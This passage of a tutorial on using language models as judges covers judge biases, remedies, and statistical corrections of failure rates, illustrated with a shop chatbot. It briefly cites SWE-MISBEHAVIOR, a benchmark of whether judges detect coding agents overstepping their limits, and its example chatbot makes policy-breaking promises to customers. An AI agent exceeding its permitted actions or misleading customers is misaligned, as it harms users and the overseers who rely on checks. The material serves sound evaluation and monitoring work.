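|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured formatted answers. The length results are more mixed, and with only 50 pairs, the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are too close to zero to show a preference for short answers. When Soumik cut one answer short, making the longer one more complete, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

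Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so favouring it isn't necessarily an error. Soumik and a second person therefore chose between the formatted and plain answers in 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judge models. But this is a rough standard, because one of the two people ran the study and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude always chose the formatted answer in mathematics and had no preference in creative writing.

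Length also mattered in Ansari and colleagues' medical test. Among answers to the same question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for which model wrote it. Some of that difference may not be bias, because a longer medical answer may cover more of what the physician needs to know.

### Language

A judge may also be less accurate in some languages than in others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions professionally translated from English into 14 languages. Each judge had to choose between the correct answer and one wrong answer.

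When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. The gap was smallest in mathematics and engineering and larger in subjects such as psychology and business. A judge must be able to answer the questions itself to do well on this test, so the gap partly reflects how well the model can answer them in each language.

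Zhou and colleagues then paired an answer in English with one in another language and varied which was correct. The prompt told the judges to ignore language. When the question was in English, most judges were still more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which means they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, the favoured language depended on the judge. Aya Expanse still favoured English, while M-Prometheus favoured the language of the question.

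One proposed cause is familiarity, measured by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. If judges favour predictable text, they may favour English because they have seen so much of it. Zhou and colleagues found only a modest link between perplexity and preference (correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4). When perplexity was equal, the language of an answer still affected the verdict, especially for Yoruba. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that familiarity didn't fully explain self-preference.

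If the shop's chatbot scores lower in Swahili than in English, either the chatbot or the judge may be worse in Swahili. The shop needs scores from Swahili speakers to find out.

### Can a judge grade work it could not produce?

Recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one. Roytburg and colleagues compare this to a student who may do better on a multiple-choice exam than on open questions, and their control provides some evidence for it. The judge had to choose between a correct answer and another model's wrong one on reading-comprehension questions that it had itself answered wrongly. The published figures imply that three judges (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout) gave the correct answer an average probability of 59% to 71%, which is better than the 50% of random guessing but far too low to rely on.

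So a judge can sometimes grade work beyond its own ability, but much less reliably. Roytburg and colleagues note that many earlier studies also found that models which do better at a task judge it better. But a model that can solve a problem can still misjudge answers to it, as GPT-4 did with arithmetic.

A judge model also seems to need a minimum size. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 0.6B on RewardBench's pairs of answers. Even when it reasoned first, the model was right less than half the time on the hard chat questions and the safety questions.

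### Do reasoning models judge better?

Jayarao and colleagues also compared reasoning with other ways to help a judge. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 3 4B, the largest model they tested, and the computing power each method used relative to a plain prompt without reasoning.

| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
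| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Reasoning helped most on hard chat questions and on mathematics and code, where the judge can work through the problem. A rubric worked better than reasoning on safety. This makes sense because whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy that a judge can't work out by reasoning.

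Reasoning also made the judge harder to distract. When another model had padded the worse answer, reasoning raised the judge's consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. The models tested were very small, so a large judge may gain less.

More reasoning doesn't seem to remove self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on the rules that a program can check rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The uncertainty ranges overlap, however. The ratio can also rise even if the judge wrongly passes fewer of its own outputs, as long as its errors on other models' outputs fall faster. GPT-5's ratio hardly changed between low and high effort. Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

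### Which remedies work?

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 MT-Bench pairs with human verdicts. The combined remedy uses a prompt with both a rubric and step-by-step analysis, runs it in both orders, and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. The table shows agreement with people:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Step-by-step analysis | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
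| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

The combined remedy clearly helped Claude and Flash, and probably Llama. Soumik emphasises that Flash scored higher than Claude at about a fifteenth of the cost. The 1.5-point lead could easily be chance, but the saving is still attractive.

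Part of the gain from using both orders depends on how many ties the human verdicts contain. People had called 24% of these pairs a tie, so a judge that declares more ties matches more of those verdicts. Using both orders lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3% on 200 deceptive pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always better and every tie therefore counts as an error. Step-by-step analysis was safer, raising Claude's agreement on those pairs from 74% to 87%.

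Bias could also rise when agreement with people improved. With the combined remedy, Claude's agreement with people on the MT-Bench pairs rose by 11.5 percentage points, but its preference for formatting also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its length score went from −0.12 to 0.14. Step-by-step analysis alone reduced Claude's preference for formatting to 0.49. No remedy reduced the preference for longer answers in all the judges.

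*Telling the judge to ignore the bias* is the easiest option, but the evidence that it works is weak. Zhou and colleagues' judges favoured English despite such an instruction. Ansari and colleagues told their eight judges not to guess who had written each answer, and all eight still favoured their own answers.

*A panel of different judges* works better against self-preference, because the other members can outvote the one that favours its own output. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, a majority vote among judges from five model families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4. On the simpler rules, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

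A panel can't outvote an error that most of its members share. Among 60 rules that every model had broken, Pombal and colleagues' judges often wrongly passed the same ones. Soumik's five judges would have the same problem with formatting, since four of them strongly favoured it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Averaging the ratings of several such judges wouldn't bring them closer to what people mean by "wordy".

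A stronger judge usually makes fewer mistakes, but the results for Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 suggest that it may favour its own output more. Pombal and colleagues cite an analysis of panels of judges in which more accurate members show higher individual self-preference. The analysis also doesn't measure the panel's own verdicts, so it doesn't support their claim that panels reduce self-preference mainly because of high-quality members.

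*A fine-tuned judge*, which has had extra training in evaluation, can lack a bias that other judges share. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that Skywork was the only one of four judges that didn't favour longer answers, possibly because of its training. But such training may not carry over to new material. When Zhou and colleagues mixed languages, M-Prometheus, a judge trained for several languages, was the most accurate open model in English but did relatively worse in the others. They suspect it was trained only on pairs in the same language. When both answers were in the same language, Prometheus 2, an older general-purpose judge, was one of the two weakest models in every language.

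The shop can address formatting more simply, whichever judge it uses, by converting all replies to the same format before judging them. Soumik recommends this, though the study didn't test it. But customers still see the original formatting, so the judge will miss a badly laid-out list that confuses them.

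## How can the methods be combined and checked on one's own data?

The shoe shop has several decisions to make about its chatbot, and no single method suits all of them. The table also includes ordinary code, for checks that don't need a model.

| Method | Decision it suits | What it returns | Judge calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Block a release for faults a program can find | Pass or fail | None | Can't assess meaning |
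| Single-output scoring | Monitor live use | A score or a yes/no verdict | 1 per output | The level of the scores depends on the judge model |
| G-Eval | Monitor a quality that varies by degree | A fractional score | 1 per output with token probabilities, about 20 without | Many current judges hide the probabilities |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose a version | A winner or a tie | 2 per pair of outputs | The winner may still be unacceptable |
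| DAG | Block a release or diagnose a fault | A score and the path to it | 1 per step on the route | One wrong answer can decide the score |

The call count for comparisons is for two versions, and it rises quickly with more.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for developers, likewise advises choosing the method by the failure to be measured. Its example is an agent that cancels orders. The evaluation might check that the agent picked the right order, and that it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. If the system keeps a log, code can check the second point exactly.

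### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the shop saves 2,000 customer questions about returns and has the old and new versions of its chatbot answer each one. It then evaluates the replies in four steps:

1. *Code* checks that the link to the returns form works, and that the chatbot says "I've emailed your label" only if the log shows that it did.
2. *A policy gate* is the first question in a graph. The judge gets the customer's question, the reply and the returns policy, and answers whether the reply promises anything the policy doesn't allow. If so, the reply scores 0.
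3. *G-Eval* scores the clarity of the replies that pass the gate.
4. *Pairwise comparison* asks which version's reply is more helpful to the customer, in both orders.

The shop runs the gate even on replies that fail a code check, because a reply with a dead link may also make a false promise. These are the results, which are invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fail a code check | 14 | 6 |
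| Replies flagged at the policy gate | 117 (5.85%) | 151 (7.55%) |
| Average clarity of replies that pass the gate | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Comparisons won (320 are ties) | 600 | 1,080 |

The whole evaluation takes about 11,700 judge calls if the judge provides token probabilities. The two clarity averages cover slightly different sets because each version failed the gate on different questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which both versions passed.

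If each tie counts as half a win, the new version's win rate is (1,080 + 160) / 2,000 = 62%. The new version is also clearer and has fewer dead links, but the gate flags it more often.

### When the better version breaks more rules

Suppose the old version broke the policy in 20 replies and the new one in 60, though the shop doesn't know this yet. The new version is more accommodating, which usually makes its replies more helpful, but sometimes it offers 60 days for returns, "worn or not". A judge that assesses only helpfulness will tend to prefer such a reply.

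Adding the policy to the comparison prompt would hardly change the result. Even if the new version had won all 60 of those comparisons and the judge now counted each as a loss, its win rate would fall only from 62% to 59%. Breaches are too rare to noticeably change a win rate or an average score.

The shop should therefore not release the new version yet. It should read the flagged replies, fix whatever leads the chatbot to promise too much, and repeat all four steps, because a more cautious version may also be less helpful. Ideally, the shop sets its limit on breaches before it sees the win rate, so that it isn't tempted to relax the limit if the win rate is good.

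### A sample labelled by people

All of this depends on the judges, so the shop has to check them against people. For the policy gate, skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for checking a judge, recommends about 100 cases that an expert has marked "pass" or "fail", roughly half of each. The developer splits them into three parts:

- 10% to 20% supply worked examples for the judge's prompt.
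- 40% to 45% are for tuning. The developer rewrites the prompt until the judge gets more than 90% of the passes and more than 90% of the failures right.
- 40% to 45% are for one final test.

The final test needs its own cases because a prompt tuned on particular replies will do better on those replies than on new ones. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this applies even to informal tuning, such as looking at a few disagreements and changing a sentence of the prompt.

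A sample of this size can identify a bad judge but is too small to confirm that a judge is good. The final test would contain about 22 failures. If the judge catches 20 of them (91%), its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%.

Finding the failures is also hard. At a breach rate of 1%, the shop would have to read about 5,000 replies to find 50 breaches. If it took them from the judge's own flags instead, the sample would contain only breaches the judge had caught, so the judge would seem to catch everything. Customer complaints are a better source. So are good replies that someone has altered to break the policy, although these may be easier or harder to spot than real breaches. Altered material was much harder in a case reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, where Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people on ordinary medical concepts (κ = 0.78) but poorly on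 altered ones (κ = 0.24).

The other two judges need their own labels. People have to rate some replies for clarity and, for some pairs, choose between the two replies without knowing which version produced each one.

### Cohen's kappa on rare faults

Suppose a member of staff and the judge both check 100 replies for policy breaches:

| | Judge: breach | Judge: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
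| Person: breach | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Person: no breach | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

They agree on 16 + 72 = 88 replies. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance. The person labels 20% of the replies "breach" and the judge labels 24%, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65.

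This judge catches 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the good replies. With the same error rates on 1,000 replies containing only 20 breaches, it would agree with the person on 90% of the replies, slightly more than before. But κ would be 0.21 because chance agreement would rise from 66% to 87%, even though the judge is no worse.

This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tested whether judges detect when coding agents overstep their limits. On rare kinds of violation, some judges had a κ near or below zero despite high raw agreement. A low κ on rare faults is therefore a reason to look at the table of counts before rejecting the judge.

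Plain κ is also too strict for scores, because it treats a 4 as just as wrong as a 1 when the other rater gave a 5. Quadratic-weighted κ fixes this by counting a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for a judge's scores and compares the result with the κ values between pairs of its five human experts.

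### Choosing the measure that fits the decision

To use the judge as a gate, the shop needs to know the share of breaches it catches (its sensitivity) and the share of good replies it wrongly flags. A correlation gives neither, which is one reason *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* favors judges that answer yes or no. "Positive" can mean a fault in one source and a good answer in another. When Ip warns that false positives are dangerous, he means bad outputs that the metric passed.

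To compare two versions, the shop needs a judge that preserves the difference between them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the judge multiplies the true difference by a fixed factor called Youden's J, which is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. For a judge that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of good replies, J is 0.85, so a true difference of 2 percentage points shows up as a 1.7-point gap between the two versions' flag rates.

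Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and on bad outputs, which always ranks judges in the same order as J. In one of their examples, about 8% of the outputs contained a violation:

| | Violations caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 15% | 85% | 81% |
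| Judge B | 57% | 8% | 90% | 75% |

Judge B has the higher ordinary accuracy because most of the outputs were good. In 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the tested models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% when selecting by ordinary accuracy.

But J does not include the random noise that false alarms add. If only 1% of replies contained a violation, Judge B would need about 10% fewer replies than Judge A to detect the same difference between two versions. The false-alarm rate should therefore count for more when faults are very rare.

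If the shop uses clarity scores to track an average, it should compare the judge's average with the average of people's scores. If it blocks replies below a pass mark, it should count the replies the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails. For pairwise comparison, it should measure the judge's agreement with people, with ties included.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

The gate flagged 5.85% of the old version's replies. Some flags are false alarms, and the judge also missed some breaches. If x is the true breach rate, the judge catches 90% of breaches and it wrongly flags 5% of good replies, then:

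flag rate = 0.90 × x + 0.05 × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives:

x = (flag rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01

The true rate is 1%, less than a fifth of the measured rate. Of the 117 flags, 18 are real and 99 are false. The same calculation for the new version gives a true rate of (0.0755 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 3%.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests that make errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges and show how to calculate the uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

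[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² f(1 − f)/g + x² s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)²

Here p is the flag rate among n replies, f is the false-alarm rate estimated from g labelled good replies, and s is the sensitivity estimated from b labelled breaches. The table shows what this means for the old version's 1%, with 50 labelled breaches:

| Labelled good replies | Uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 7.1 points |
| 500 | ± 2.5 points |
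| 2,000 | ± 1.6 points |
| Both error rates known exactly | ± 1.2 points |

With 50 good replies, the true breach rate could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply a breach rate of 2.2%. If the judge flagged fewer than 5% of replies, the formula would give a negative rate, which the shop would have to treat as zero.

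An even split of good replies and breaches is therefore a poor mix for this purpose. A rule from Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies about 11 good replies for every breach. The even split is better for testing whether the judge catches breaches at all.

They also give a condition for when the correction is more precise than having people label a random sample of replies and counting the failures. For a judge with these error rates and a very large number of judged replies, their condition implies that this is true only if the true failure rate is between about 8% and 87%. At 1%, the shop would get a more precise estimate by counting. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than counting.

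The judge can still help people find the breaches. If staff read all 117 flagged replies, they will confirm 18 breaches. Dividing 18 by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 20 breaches in 2,000 replies, or 1%, and the uncertainty is now only about half a percentage point either way. The false-alarm rate no longer matters, because people have removed the false alarms.

A release decision only requires knowing whether the breach rate is above the shop's limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this. The test estimates the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, then sets the highest flag rate at which the model may pass, allowing for uncertainty in those estimates.

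### When the judge treats the two versions differently

Comparing the corrected rates, 1% and 3%, assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions. Suppose the new version's friendly style leads the judge to wrongly flag 7% of that version's good replies. Then 7.55% flagged would mean a breach rate of only 0.7%, and the new version would be safer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case on biology questions where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate by the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The judge was far better at spotting Qwen's wrong answers than Gemma's, and the correction amplified the mismatch.

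Fiedler recommends labelling outputs from each model separately and reporting the judge's J for each, along with the difference between the two values. Reading the flagged outputs works for the shop here too, and staff would confirm 18 breaches by the old version and 54 by the new one. The old version could have as many breaches as the new one only if the judge had caught just 30% of the old version's breaches.

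### Prediction-powered inference

Most recent work uses a different correction, prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's average over all the outputs. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 200 sampled replies (6%) and people find 2 breaches (1%). The judge's rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so the developer corrects its rate over all the outputs from 5.85% to 0.85%. The method also works for scores, such as ratings of clarity.

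In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes/no labels and large samples. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its scores are unreliable. In Fiedler's biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

The choice also depends on how the developer picked the labelled replies. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula also works on a sample with extra breaches, provided the judge's error rates are the same in that sample as on the other replies.

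Arawjo offers a formula for how much a judge adds. If people label m of N outputs and the squared correlation between judge and human scores is r², the result is as precise as this many human labels alone:

m / (1 − r²(1 − m/N))

If people rate the clarity of 100 of the 2,000 replies and r² is 0.49, those 100 ratings give as precise an estimate as about 187 would without the judge. For the policy gate, r² is only 0.13 because breaches are rare, so 100 labels give the precision of 114. Arawjo suggests an r² of at least 0.4, treats a judge below 0.2 as not worth using, and recommends 30 or more human labels for each version.

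Model scores that agree well with human scores can still give false confidence if they aren't corrected for bias. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics, where trained raters had given each topic about the same average score. Six language models also scored the essays, and the average of their scores agreed well with the human scores (weighted κ = 0.66). A standard test found a significant difference between the topics in the model scores (p = 0.0002) but not in the human scores (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low, and with so many essays, even a small bias produced a significant result. After Arawjo corrected the model scores using 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

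In simulations with rating scales, the risk of such a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error gives steadier scores, so its bias is more likely to show up in a statistical test as a real difference.

Researchers also apply these corrections to win rates. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper uses this judge only where a classifier expects it to agree with people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

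### Fitting several metrics to human ratings

Sometimes a developer has ratings, such as thumbs up or down from customers, but doesn't know which criteria explain them. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, turn such ratings into a weighted set of metrics:

1. A language model writes 17 candidate judges, most of them for a single criterion or with a rubric.
2. The software adds 48 existing metrics and keeps the 30 that seem most relevant to the task.
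3. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human ratings. The software keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits them again.
4. A report shows the developer the metrics and their weights.

The table compares the result with a single judge given the instructions written for the human raters. The figures are Kendall's tau correlations with human ratings.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, one judge | GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics | Qwen3 32B, one judge | Qwen3 32B, AutoMetrics |
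|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten cases, though several of the gains are small. On travel plans with GPT-4o mini, it did no better than chance. That task had only 37 ratings for training, and a regression fitted to so few can easily pick up coincidental patterns. On the three larger datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one judge model work less well with another, so a developer who changes the judge should fit them again.

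The shop could use AutoMetrics to learn what makes a reply helpful, but a weighted sum shouldn't replace the policy gate. If customers provide the ratings, the regression may well reward replies that promise 60 days.
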